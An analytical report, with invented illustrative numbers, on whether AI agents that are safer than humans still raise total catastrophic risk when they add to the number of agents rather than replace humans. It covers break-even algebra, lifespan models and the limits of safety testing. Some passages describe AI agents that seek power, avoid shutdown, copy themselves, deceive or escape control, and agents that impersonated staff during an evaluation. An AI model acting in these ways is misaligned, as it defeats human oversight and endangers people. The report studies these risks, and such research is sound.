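# Whether Safer AI Agents Still Raise Total Catastrophic Risk When They Add to the Number of Agents

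## The question and the terms it needs

AI agents are software systems that pursue a task over several steps and act on the world along the way, for example by sending email, writing and running code, signing in to accounts and paying for things. The total risk of catastrophe depends on how many agents there are as well as how dangerous each one is. An AI agent may well be less likely to cause a catastrophe than a human who does the same work, but it can still raise the total risk if the human keeps working too. It lowers the total only if it replaces the human.

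Suppose a firm has 100 human assistants, and an AI assistant is half as likely as a human one to cause a catastrophe in a given year (all numbers here are invented). If each human counts as one unit of risk, the firm starts at 100. Replacing the humans with 100 AI assistants lowers its risk to 50. Keeping the humans and adding 1,000 AI assistants raises it to 100 + 500 = 600. The AI assistant is the same product in both cases, so a safety test of it would give the same result, even though the firm's risk falls in one case and rises in the other.

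The addition is approximate. It assumes, for instance, that the assistants go wrong independently of one another and that none of the thousand does anything to prevent a catastrophe, and either assumption can be false.

### The terms

For this question, an agent is a human or an AI system that pursues tasks over several steps and can act on the world. The term covers both because the question compares them. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, use the word only for AI and treat agency as a matter of degree. A system has more agency the more directly it acts in the world towards distant goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to reach them. An image classifier has hardly any. On their account, a bare language model is not an agent either. It becomes one when a developer adds scaffolding, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and planning steps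 that let it pursue a goal, so one model can be part of any number of agents.

An AI assistant is an AI agent that works on behalf of a particular user. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues add that the assistant acts in line with what its user expects, in a 2024 framework summarised by the AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026). This report omits that condition because assistants that depart from their users' expectations are among the cases that matter most.

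A catastrophe is an event with mass deaths or lasting damage to civilisation. This definition excludes most incidents reported today. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the publication list of a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports that in October 2026 AI agents in an outside alignment evaluation probed the institute's website and impersonated its staff. This was a security failure far short of a catastrophe, and the agents reached no private data.

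At the other end, a catastrophe need not be an extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) keeps the two apart when it counts probability. Write C for a civilisation-scale catastrophe, E for an existential outcome, and Q for the chance of avoiding every such outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control without any single disaster. A published estimate of extinction risk is therefore not an estimate of catastrophe risk, and either risk can change without the other.

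The rate per agent is the probability per year that one agent causes a catastrophe for any reason. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can call, separates misuse, where a criminal uses an agent to do harm, from mistakes and misalignment, where the agent takes an action that nobody wanted. The rate per agent includes all three. The relative rate, r, is the AI agent's rate divided by the human's, which is 0.5 in the firm above.

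Any such rate is an average over very different agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which asks whether insurers can cover AI agents, contrasts a start-up's coding agent that might delete a codebase with a large company's voice agent that might give customers harmful financial advice. Neither is likely to cause mass deaths. If only a few agents have the access and skill to cause a catastrophe, they account for nearly all of the total risk, and the average is a poor estimate of the risk from a typical agent.

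Total risk is the probability that at least one catastrophe, from any agent, occurs in a given period. Whether AI agents raise or lower it must be judged against a baseline, which is what would have happened without them. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the firm that added 1,000 AI assistants would otherwise have hired 500 more people. Without the assistants, it would have had 600 humans and 600 units of risk, the same amount of risk it has now.

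The displacement share, d, is the number of humans who stop being a source of the risk for each AI agent added. It ranges from 0 in coexistence, where AI agents are added and no human source of risk goes away, to 1 in substitution, where each AI agent takes the place of one human. In the firm that cancelled its hiring, d was 0.5, and the total stayed the same because d equalled the relative rate. A new user is a person who gets an AI assistant and never had a human one, so the added agent displaces nobody.

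### What counts as one agent

An AI system can be safer than a human per task but more dangerous per year because it does more tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human assistant completes 1,000 tasks a year, an AI assistant completes 50,000, and the AI is one-tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe on each task. The AI is then five times as dangerous over the year. A developer who quotes the risk per task and a critic who quotes the risk per year could both be right.

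The gap in working time alone is substantial. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, count an agent as one continuously running session of a model, and their conversion into full-time employees implies that one such session supplies about 4.2 times the weekly hours of a person. An agent that really ran all week would have to be less than about a quarter as dangerous per hour as a human at work just to match that human over a year, before any allowance for its speed. (The human side needs care too. People can cause harm outside working hours, so a human's yearly rate has to cover the whole year and not only the shifts.)

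Counting users avoids some of this, but use per person changes over time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that six months after joining, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many types of work (TechRepublic, *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses*). The number of tasks can therefore grow even when the number of users stays the same.

Computing activity isn't a good stand-in either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, divides its traffic into agents, people and a mixed group. Inc. Russia, citing figures published by the venture fund Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, reports that on a seven-day average the agents process 7.3 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the people 1.4 trillion. This roughly five-to-one ratio mostly measures rereading, because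 more than 85% of the agents' tokens are context that the model has already seen and rereads at every step. The ratio also comes from a single platform and depends on how one divides the mixed traffic.

Counting models is the coarsest choice, because releasing one model adds one to the count whether ten copies run or ten million.

The most workable unit is the running copy, because it is what takes actions and can sensibly be compared with a person. Copies start and stop, so a yearly rate must be multiplied by the average number running at once. For example, a thousand copies that each run for a tenth of the year add up to a hundred agent-years. Copies of one model also share its faults, so their failures are not independent.

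Sub-agents make even this count hard to establish. An agent can call copies of itself to handle parts of a job. Chan and colleagues note that each copy is an additional point of failure and that nobody had a method for determining when an agent has created one. If each of the firm's 1,000 AI assistants starts four helpers, 5,000 agents are at work in a firm that believes it has 1,000. The lower count still works if the rate already includes whatever the helpers do. The error comes from combining a rate measured on single copies with a count that leaves out the helpers.

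### How many there are

User numbers are the easiest to find. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by September or October 2026, according to the table accompanying ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). At a briefing on 2 December 2026, OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion users, of whom more than 100 million pay, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Google's Gemini app and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users, though TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* cautions against comparing monthly figures with OpenAI's weekly ones. The totals also can't just be added together, because many people presumably use more than one of these services.

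A chatbot that only answers questions does little in the world by itself, so most of this is not yet a count of agents.

OpenAI's "dots", introduced in September 2026, are much closer to the definition. A dot is a personal agent that is always on and acts without a prompt. It has its own cloud computer, can sign in to website accounts with the user's permission, and can pay for purchases if the user confirms each payment. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports that a dot can reach more than 10,000 plug-ins and services. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes the same announcement, in which OpenAI described the newer dots as less likely to ask for permission that the user has already given. At the December briefing, the company opened dots to the $20-a-month plan. The 100 million paying customers are a rough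 upper limit on how many people could now have a dot, and far fewer may be running one.

The best available figure for the number of running copies is a projection of capacity. Li and Bye used expected memory-chip shipments to estimate how many processors manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each processor can run at once. With today's most capable models, the hardware could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents, enough to match the weekly hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, it could support about 1.9 billion agents. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. Slow data-centre construction could delay this growth, and Li and Bye acknowledge that demand could fall short and leave a glut. Still, Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's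 capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. In July, while making a case for Meta's spending, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors he thought it extremely likely that billions of people would have a personal agent within five years (reported in tportal's *Mark Zuckerberg želi milijarde AI agenata. Je li nam to doista potrebno?*).

Only capable agents could cause a catastrophe, and the capability of current ones is uneven. When Epoch AI gave six models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Agents are also concentrated in software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls they make through Anthropic's public interface, according to a company analysis described in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. A count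 of all running agents therefore overstates the number that could cause a catastrophe today, perhaps by a great deal.

### Where the question comes from

Forecasters have long cared about the number of AI copies for economic reasons. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 forum essay, observed that a hundred million AI systems, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce. Whatever harm each system might do is also multiplied by the number of systems.

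*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) comes closest in form. In its model, each firm chooses how many agents to deploy and how much to spend on checking their work, and more agents mean more total exposure. Unlike in the example of the firm with 100 assistants, the rate per agent isn't fixed. A firm that is liable for damage has more reason to check its agents as it runs more of them, so the rate may fall as the number grows. When nobody pays for unchecked failures, spending on checks falls towards the minimum, and firms deploy large numbers of unmonitored agents while the public bears the risk of catastrophe.

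*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that existential risk rises as more computing power goes into agentic AI, because a more capable system is more likely to escape control and would do more damage if it did. This argument concerns the risk per agent, but computing power can also buy more copies of the same system. Li and Bye estimate that the same chips could run either 1.9 billion models that each need less computing power or a smaller population of top models. Which population is more dangerous depends on how steeply the risk per agent rises with capability.

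Others have argued that having more AIs helps, or at least does little harm. In *Given one AI why not more*, LessWrong user frank adk asked whether, once one AI is powerful enough to threaten humanity, people should push more AIs past the same threshold, because some of them might take humanity's side. *The IABIED statement is not literally true*, an essay whose title refers to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that billions of high-speed digital copies of a few reasonable and benevolent people would probably not kill all humans. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that learns to imitate people.

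These last two arguments concern extinction, which is a much narrower event than a catastrophe, so the chance of catastrophe could be substantial even if the chance of extinction is low. An AI that imitated humans perfectly would have a relative rate of about 1, so each copy that displaced no one would add as much risk as one more person. For example, adding 1.9 billion such copies to a world of 8 billion people would raise total risk by roughly a quarter if risk is proportional to the number of agents. If risk is proportional to hours worked, the total would at least double, because 1.9 billion copies running around the clock would work as many hours as 8 billion people in full-time jobs.

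## Adding up the risk when agents replace humans and when they join them

The firm that added AI assistants instead of hiring more people broke even on risk because its displacement share equalled the relative rate. A short formula shows that this is the break-even condition in general.

### The break-even condition

If H humans each cause catastrophes at a rate of h per year, the probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is close to Hh, as long as Hh is well below 1.

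Now add A AI agents. Each has a rate of rh, where r is the relative rate, so together they contribute Arh. Each also displaces d humans, and that takes away Adh. The new sum is

Hh + Arh − Adh = Hh + Ah(r − d).

Since A and h are both positive, total risk falls if r is below d, rises if r is above d, and stays the same if r equals d.

In substitution, d is 1, and any AI agent safer than a human lowers the total risk. In coexistence, d is 0, and every AI agent whose rate is above zero raises it. Between these extremes, an AI agent lowers the total only if its rate is less than d times the human rate. For example, if it takes five AI agents to displace one human, d is 0.2, and each agent must be more than five times as safe as the human to lower the total.

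As a proportion of the original risk, the change is (A/H)(r − d), so its size grows in proportion to the number of AI agents per human. If r is 0.2 and d is 0.05 (invented numbers again), total risk rises by 15% with one AI agent per human and by 150% with ten.

The number of agents also limits d, because agents can't displace more humans than there are. Even if every human has stopped, d can't exceed 0.1 when agents outnumber the original humans ten to one, or 0.01 when they outnumber them a hundred to one. Replacing the whole human workforce therefore lowers the risk only if each agent is safer than a human by a factor larger than the ratio of agents to humans.

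The sum slightly overstates the probability when it is large, because it counts years with two catastrophes twice. This doesn't affect the condition, because the probability still rises with the sum. If the rates add up to S per year, the probability of at least one catastrophe in t years is 1 − e^(−St).

The formula assumes that displacing a human removes an average human's risk, so a person with half the average rate should count as half a person in d. The risk from new users needs a separate calculation, because an assistant may change how dangerous its user is.

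### The same sum as a lifespan

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2019), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, arrived at this arithmetic by asking how long a civilisation lasts once thousands or millions of individuals have the power to end it.

His model has two parameters. E is the number of entities able to end civilisation, and P is the probability that any one of them does so in a given year. He assumes that the entities act independently and that neither number changes over time. One entity gets through a year without ending civilisation with probability 1 − P. All E of them do so with probability (1 − P)^E, and they do so for y years running with probability

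(1 − P)^(Ey).

Setting this equal to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

ln 0.5 / (E ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7/(EP).

The approximation works because ln(1 − P) is close to −P when P is small, and ln 2 is about 0.69. In a large collection of identical civilisations, half would collapse by the median date, half of the rest would collapse in the next period of the same length, and so on. After 80 such periods, about one in 10^24 would be left. Sotos offered this as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that a universe with so many places for life shows no sign of other civilisations.

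Lifespan depends on the product of E and P, so neither is informative alone. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. One has many technologies that could wipe out a species, but its inhabitants are peaceful and compassionate. The other has only one such technology, but its population is warlike. The second world is probably more dangerous, even though comparing only the technologies would suggest the first is.

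P has to include accidents as well as attacks. Torres thinks that far more agents could cause an existential disaster by mistake than would do it on purpose. P also depends on the event being considered. Torres observes that an agent who wants human extinction must be willing to die and must want everyone else dead too, which rules out most states and political terrorists. Many more agents would accept mass deaths short of extinction. Sotos's event is the collapse of civilisation, which is narrower than a catastrophe, but the arithmetic holds for any event as long as E and P both refer to it.

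### Counting unequal agents, including machines

Real populations contain agents with different rates. To account for this, Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, picks a reference rate and counts an entity with k times that rate as k entities. Three entities at six times the reference rate count as eighteen. He restricts this shortcut to rates of up to about 0.1 a year, where the error is around 5%.

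If a human's rate is the reference, each AI agent counts as r humans. After the change there are H − dA humans and A agents, so the weighted count is H + A(r − d). The change breaks even when r = d, because the weighted count then stays at H.

Sotos includes machines in his count, treating a newly built superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds human thinking in nearly every field, as one more entity. He starts with 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to end civilisation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year. Median survival is then 231 years. A 3,001st entity with the same annual chance, human or machine, shortens that by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 biologists, one more entity would shorten median survival by less than seven hours. He concludes that the first superintelligence might matter no more than one extra biologist.

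That conclusion depends largely on measuring the loss in years. The loss is smaller with 30,000 biologists mainly because the median time to collapse is already only 23 years. In both cases, the added machine raises the yearly probability of collapse by about one in a million. Sotos also considered adding only one machine, whereas AI assistants come in large numbers. Adding 3,000 machines with the same rate as the biologists would halve the 231-year median.

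His second argument is that risk can't exceed 100%. If humans already had a 99% chance of ending civilisation within 20 years, machines could add at most one percentage point over that time. This is correct, but the human risk is far lower on his own figures. If three thousand people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, it has about a 94% chance of surviving 20 years. For the risk to reach 99%, each person would have to be about 77 times as dangerous.

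### How many people can end civilisation

Nobody knows E, so Sotos used a proxy from PubMed, the database of biomedical literature. From 2008 through 2015, about 180,000 people wrote at least five articles for which "genetic techniques" was a major keyword. If each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, median survival would be under four years. The 2019 paper predicted decades to centuries, on assumptions about human behaviour that Sotos called optimistic. With 180,000 people, median survival would be 385 years if P were one in a hundred million.

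Publishing five papers on genetics doesn't show that someone could make such a plague, and Sotos acknowledges that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition. He therefore also counted who had enough money. By his 2021 figures, about two dozen people and families could spend $50 billion on the project, 228 could spend $10 billion and 2,755 could spend $1 billion. If each poses a risk of one in a million per year, the group of 2,755 gives a median lifespan of 251 years, and the same formula gives roughly 29,000 years for the group of two dozen. The estimates of E therefore range from about two dozen to 180,000, and the predicted lifespan varies just as widely.

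Cooper's earlier paper, *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013), is at the pessimistic end of this range. Cooper argued that any community able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and will then destroy itself when one person designs a pathogen that kills everyone. In Sotos's terms, E grows until it includes a large part of the population. For example, if all 8 billion people had the means and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using them, the median time until someone did would be about a month.

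These lifespans all depend on a guess for P, so they are not forecasts. The ratio between two lifespans is more dependable. If AI agents double the weighted count, they halve the median lifespan, whatever the true value of P.

### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 humans can cause a catastrophe, that each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year, and that an AI agent is ten times safer, so r is 0.1. All numbers in the table are illustrative.

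| Case | Humans | AI agents | d | Sum of rates per year | Median time to a catastrophe | Chance within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,000 | 0 | – | 0.001 | 693 years | 9.5% |
| One-for-one replacement | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 6,931 years | 1.0% |
| Agents added, humans stay | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.002 | 347 years | 18.1% |
| Ten agents replace each human | 0 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 693 years | 9.5% |

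The agent is equally safe in all three cases that include it. Replacing the humans one for one makes the median ten times longer, while keeping the humans and adding 10,000 agents halves it. In the last row, only the safer agents remain, but the risk is the same as at the start because r and d are both 0.1.

The table could also describe stages of one rollout. Suppose the first 1,000 agents replace the 1,000 humans and the median rises to 6,931 years. No humans are left to displace, so each later agent only adds risk. The median is back to 693 years when the population reaches 10,000 agents, and it keeps falling as more are added. A study of the first 1,000 agents would have correctly found that AI had lowered the risk tenfold, but its value of d would not have applied to the next 9,000.

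An increase in total risk can also be too small to matter. If the 10,000 added agents were a thousand times safer than humans instead of ten times, and all the humans stayed, the median would drop from 693 years to 686. The risk would rise by only 1%, which a modest benefit elsewhere could outweigh.

### When the rates change

Both h and r can change. The rate per agent may fall as a liable firm runs more agents and checks them more closely, and it may rise as the agents become more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* considers skills such as cyberattacks and deception necessary for escaping human control. An agent without these skills may have a rate close to zero, but that rate is a poor predictor of its successor's.

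If rates change over time, one has to add up each year's sum instead of multiplying a single year's sum by the number of years. Suppose agents replace humans one for one, starting at a tenth of the human rate and doubling in danger every year as developers upgrade them. Their relative rates in the first four years are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, so replacement lowers the risk in each. The relative rate rises to 1.6 in the fifth year, and by the end of the sixth the agents have accumulated more risk than the humans would have. Replacement may be hard to reverse by then if the humans have lost their jobs and skills.

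AI can also increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. In 2021, Sotos worried less about superintelligence than about what he called savant software, which beats humans in only one or a few fields. Such software could make it much easier for a malicious person to design a dangerous microbe. In the worked example, software that gave another 1,000 people the means to cause a catastrophe would double the total risk, even if the software never caused harm on its own.

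If a person causes a catastrophe with the help of an AI agent, the event could count towards the person's rate or the agent's, but it must not count towards both. Sotos avoids this problem by treating a person and their software as a single entity.

### When agents are not independent

AI agents are less independent than people. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects many of them to run on a small number of similar models and therefore share weaknesses and biases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists this correlation and the size of the possible losses among the reasons why catastrophic risk from frontier agents is almost uninsurable in conventional private markets. The sum of the agents' catastrophe rates is still an upper limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe, but only if each rate includes what the agent does together with others. A test of a single copy would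 miss this.

### When an attempt can fail

In Sotos's model, civilisation ends as soon as one entity tries to destroy it, but real attempts often fail. In 1995, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, hoping to set off an apocalypse. According to Torres, the attack killed 12 people and sickened up to 5,000.

P is therefore better understood as the chance of an attempt or a serious error multiplied by the chance that it leads to a catastrophe. The second factor can differ greatly between agents. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that an actor must all complete. More powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step but are much rarer.

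A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the length of the chain affects the risk. Suppose a weak actor succeeds at each step half the time and a strong actor nine times out of ten. Over ten steps, the weak actor succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and the strong one about once in three, so one strong actor is more dangerous than a hundred weak ones. Over three steps, the weak actor succeeds one time in eight and the strong one about three times in four, so the hundred weak actors are much more dangerous.

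Sandberg and Nelson's full model gave the same pattern. The likely perpetrator of an attack was a powerful actor, even though weak actors were far more common. As the number of steps in an attack fell, weak actors quickly became the more likely perpetrators. When some steps were harder than others, the hardest step most limited what an actor could achieve.

An AI agent's safety therefore depends on its competence as well as how often it attempts harm. Suppose an agent attempts harm a tenth as often as a human but is as competent as the strong actor, while the human is as competent as the weak one. Over ten steps, the agent's relative rate is about 36. A developer who measured only how often it attempted harm would have reported 0.1. A developer could also overestimate the risk. A software agent that is excellent at planning but can't do the laboratory work may be stuck at the hardest step,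 and then its rate is low however often it tries.

### Who has the means

Sotos counts only entities that are able to end civilisation. Of molecular biologists, he includes just those who know how to do it. He also separates the mind that makes decisions from the systems through which it acts. Stalin could kill a million people in 1937 and 1938 because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, and Sotos remarks that the same brain in Switzerland could not have done so. By the same reasoning, an AI with no connection to the outside world adds nothing to E. Whether a copy counts depends on the accounts, tools and people it can reach, so two copies of one model can differ completely. (Defensive work can shrink E as well, by taking the means away from agents that had them.)

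The displacement share d, like r, covers only agents with the means to cause a catastrophe. If a firm replaces 1,000 clerks with AI agents, and none of the clerks could have caused mass deaths, d is zero, although a figure calculated from employment statistics would be 1. If ten of the new agents have the means to cause mass deaths, the replacement adds ten sources of catastrophic risk and removes none.

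People disagree about how much danger would emerge if the means to cause a catastrophe spread. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that past bioterrorism was rare and weak mostly because of technological limits. On that view, many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and AI could make it so. Sandberg and Nelson's result is compatible with this, because removing steps from the chain shifts the danger towards the many weak actors. Their model does not specify how many of those actors want a catastrophe. If very few do, E could grow a great deal while the average P fell.

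### When catastrophes differ in size

Measuring total risk as the probability of a catastrophe counts one that kills a million people the same as one that kills a billion. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a simple model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, that separates how often events occur from how large their losses are. In this model, events occur at random at some average rate, each causes a loss of random size, and the total loss is the sum of those losses.

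This gives a second break-even condition for replacement. If a catastrophe caused by an AI agent is on average s times as large as one caused by a human, adding agents lowers the expected loss only when rs is below d. Suppose agents replace humans one for one, and are half as likely to cause a catastrophe but cause catastrophes three times as large. Catastrophes would then be rarer, but the expected number of deaths would rise by half. s could be large if AI agents can design bioweapons or control robots, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives as its two examples of abilities that would make a rogue AI more destructive.

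### One very dangerous agent

So far every agent has had a small rate, but a single agent with a large one can account for nearly all of the total risk. Sotos shows this with his 2,755 people and families who could spend $1 billion. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, median survival is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% chance, median survival falls to 4.2 years, and that one contributes about 98% of the summed risk.

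The same is true of his superintelligence when he assumes it is dangerous. He sets its rate at 5% a year, deliberately far higher than a 2008 survey of researchers, which gave a 5% chance that such a machine would kill a billion people before 2100. He describes adding it as equivalent to giving 50,000 more people the means to end civilisation, and argues that 50,000 such people are more likely than the superintelligence and will come sooner. He may be right, but adding the superintelligence to his 3,000 biologists would cut median survival from 231 years to about 13, which is hard to reconcile with the title of his paper.

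At higher rates the simple weights are no longer accurate, and an agent's exact weight, −ln(1 − P), must be used instead. An agent with P of 0.5 weighs as much as about 690,000 people at one in a million each. At 0.99 it weighs as much as 4.6 million, and the weight grows without limit as P approaches 1. If the agent with P of 0.5 joins the 1,000 humans of the worked example, the median is about one year, and removing all the humans would lengthen it by only half a day.

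The break-even condition still gives the right direction if r is the true average, but that average becomes very hard to measure. Suppose 9,999 of 10,000 AI agents are harmless and one has a P of 0.5. If a human's P is one in a million, the agents' average P is 50 times as high. An inspector who examined 100 agents at random would have a 99% chance of missing the dangerous one.

Risk may be distributed the same way in human populations. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* calls the fraction of people who would choose to take even a ruinous or self-defeating action "the apocalyptic residual". For almost everyone else, the chance of deliberately causing mass destruction may be practically zero. An average chance of one in a million could mean that each person has a tiny chance every year, or that one person in a million is certain to act at the first opportunity.

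For 1,000 people, these two possibilities give the same risk in the first year, about 0.1%, but different risks after that. If everyone has a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk continues, and the median time until one happens is 693 years. If the danger comes from rare individuals, a group that gets through the first year contains none of them, and it stays safe until its members change or new people join. In that case, adding people is dangerous mostly because any newcomer might be one of those individuals.

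Uncertainty about a new AI model has a similar effect on the sum. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its agents are a hundred times safer than humans and a 10% chance that they are five times as dangerous. The expected value of the relative rate r is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5, or about 0.51. If d is 0.3, releasing the model would probably lower the total risk, since there is a 90% chance that r is far below d. But over a period short enough for the total to stay small, the release would still raise the expected risk, because the expected value of r is above d. Almost all of that value comes from the 10% chance that the agents are more dangerous.

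## Measuring how dangerous one agent is, and against which human

Average damage is the easiest measure to compare between an AI agent and a human, because ordinary accidents happen often enough to count. But the relative rate r concerns only catastrophes, and an agent that does less damage than a human on average can still be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

In an example with invented numbers, a human causes 1 unit of damage a year on average and an AI agent causes 0.5. Ordinary mistakes account for 0.4 of the agent's figure. The other 0.1 comes from a one-in-a-million chance per year of a catastrophe that does 100,000 units of damage. On average, a million of these agents would do half as much damage as a million humans, but they would also cause one catastrophe a year, with a 63% chance of at least one in any given year. If a human has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing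 the same catastrophe, r is 10, and even replacing humans with agents one for one makes catastrophes ten times as frequent.

A trial would almost certainly miss this. If a developer ran 1,000 of the agents for a year, there would be a 99.9% chance of no catastrophe, in which case the measured average damage would be about 0.4. If the developer then halved the ordinary mistakes, the measured average would fall to 0.2, but a catastrophe would be just as likely. A trial can also overstate the danger. An agent that constantly breaks small things but can't reach anything dangerous would do worse than a human in the same trial, even though its r is close to zero.

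### What a clean test record proves

Suppose testers run an agent n times and it never fails. If it has a probability p of failing on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%.

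Catastrophes are far too rare for testers to measure an agent's danger by counting them. Sotos assumed that each biologist in his model had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Testers would need 3 million agent-years without a catastrophe to show that an AI agent is no more dangerous than that, and 30 million to show that it is ten times safer.

Counting tasks instead of years doesn't help much. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. Even if a model completed that many tasks without failure, the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000 per task. An agent that does 50,000 tasks a year could still fail almost three times a year.

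A large deployment would gather the evidence quickly, but it would also expose people to the risk that the test is supposed to measure. Li and Bye think the hardware could support 1.9 billion agents at once with a cheaper model. That many agents would complete 3 million agent-years in about 14 hours.

The bound also depends on each run being an independent draw from the conditions the agent will meet in use. If 1,000 runs consist of ten scenarios, each repeated a hundred times, and the scenario decides whether the agent fails, the testers have only ten observations and a bound of 26%. If real use differs from all ten scenarios, the bound does not apply to it.

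### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

Running a model many times on the same input can show how close it is to failing, while a single run shows only whether it failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in testing. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested Anthropic's models.

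Their basic quantity is the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that a model's answer to that query shows some unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 for it, although a single test would probably record a refusal. If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each once, the probability of at least one bad answer is the aggregate risk:

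1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the same calculation as the total risk from many agents, with queries in place of agents. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer give an aggregate risk of 63%. One query with a 63% chance of a bad answer and 99,999 harmless ones would give the same total.

The difficulty is that a small test doesn't include the worst queries that a large deployment will bring. A test of 1,000 queries contains about one from the most dangerous 0.1%, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about one from the most dangerous 0.001%. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

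ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries scoring above ψ follows a straight line at the top end once one takes its logarithm:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst query among n, they set S to 1/n and read off the score.

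This means each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −log p for the worst query by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶ (invented numbers). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If this continues, it will be 4.5 for the worst of 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for the worst of 100,000. That last probability is about 1 in 2,400, roughly 400 times as high as for the worst of 1,000 queries.

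The main experiments asked whether models would give instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each chemical or substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries. Jones and colleagues tested 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer instead of sampling many answers and judging each.

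The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When these misuse forecasts used 900 queries to predict results for 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error across all settings was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the ones that missed were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or more than 3,000-fold. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted one curve to all the test scores instead of the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

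The researchers forecast aggregate risk for deployments of up to 500,000 queries. With tests of 1,000 queries, their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. In a more realistic check, they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted any answer that contained a keyword from working instructions. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

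They also looked at misaligned actions, which are closer to what an agent might do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no prompt in the test had made the misaligned choice more likely than the alternative, and those are the cases where a developer needs a forecast. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it has tools.

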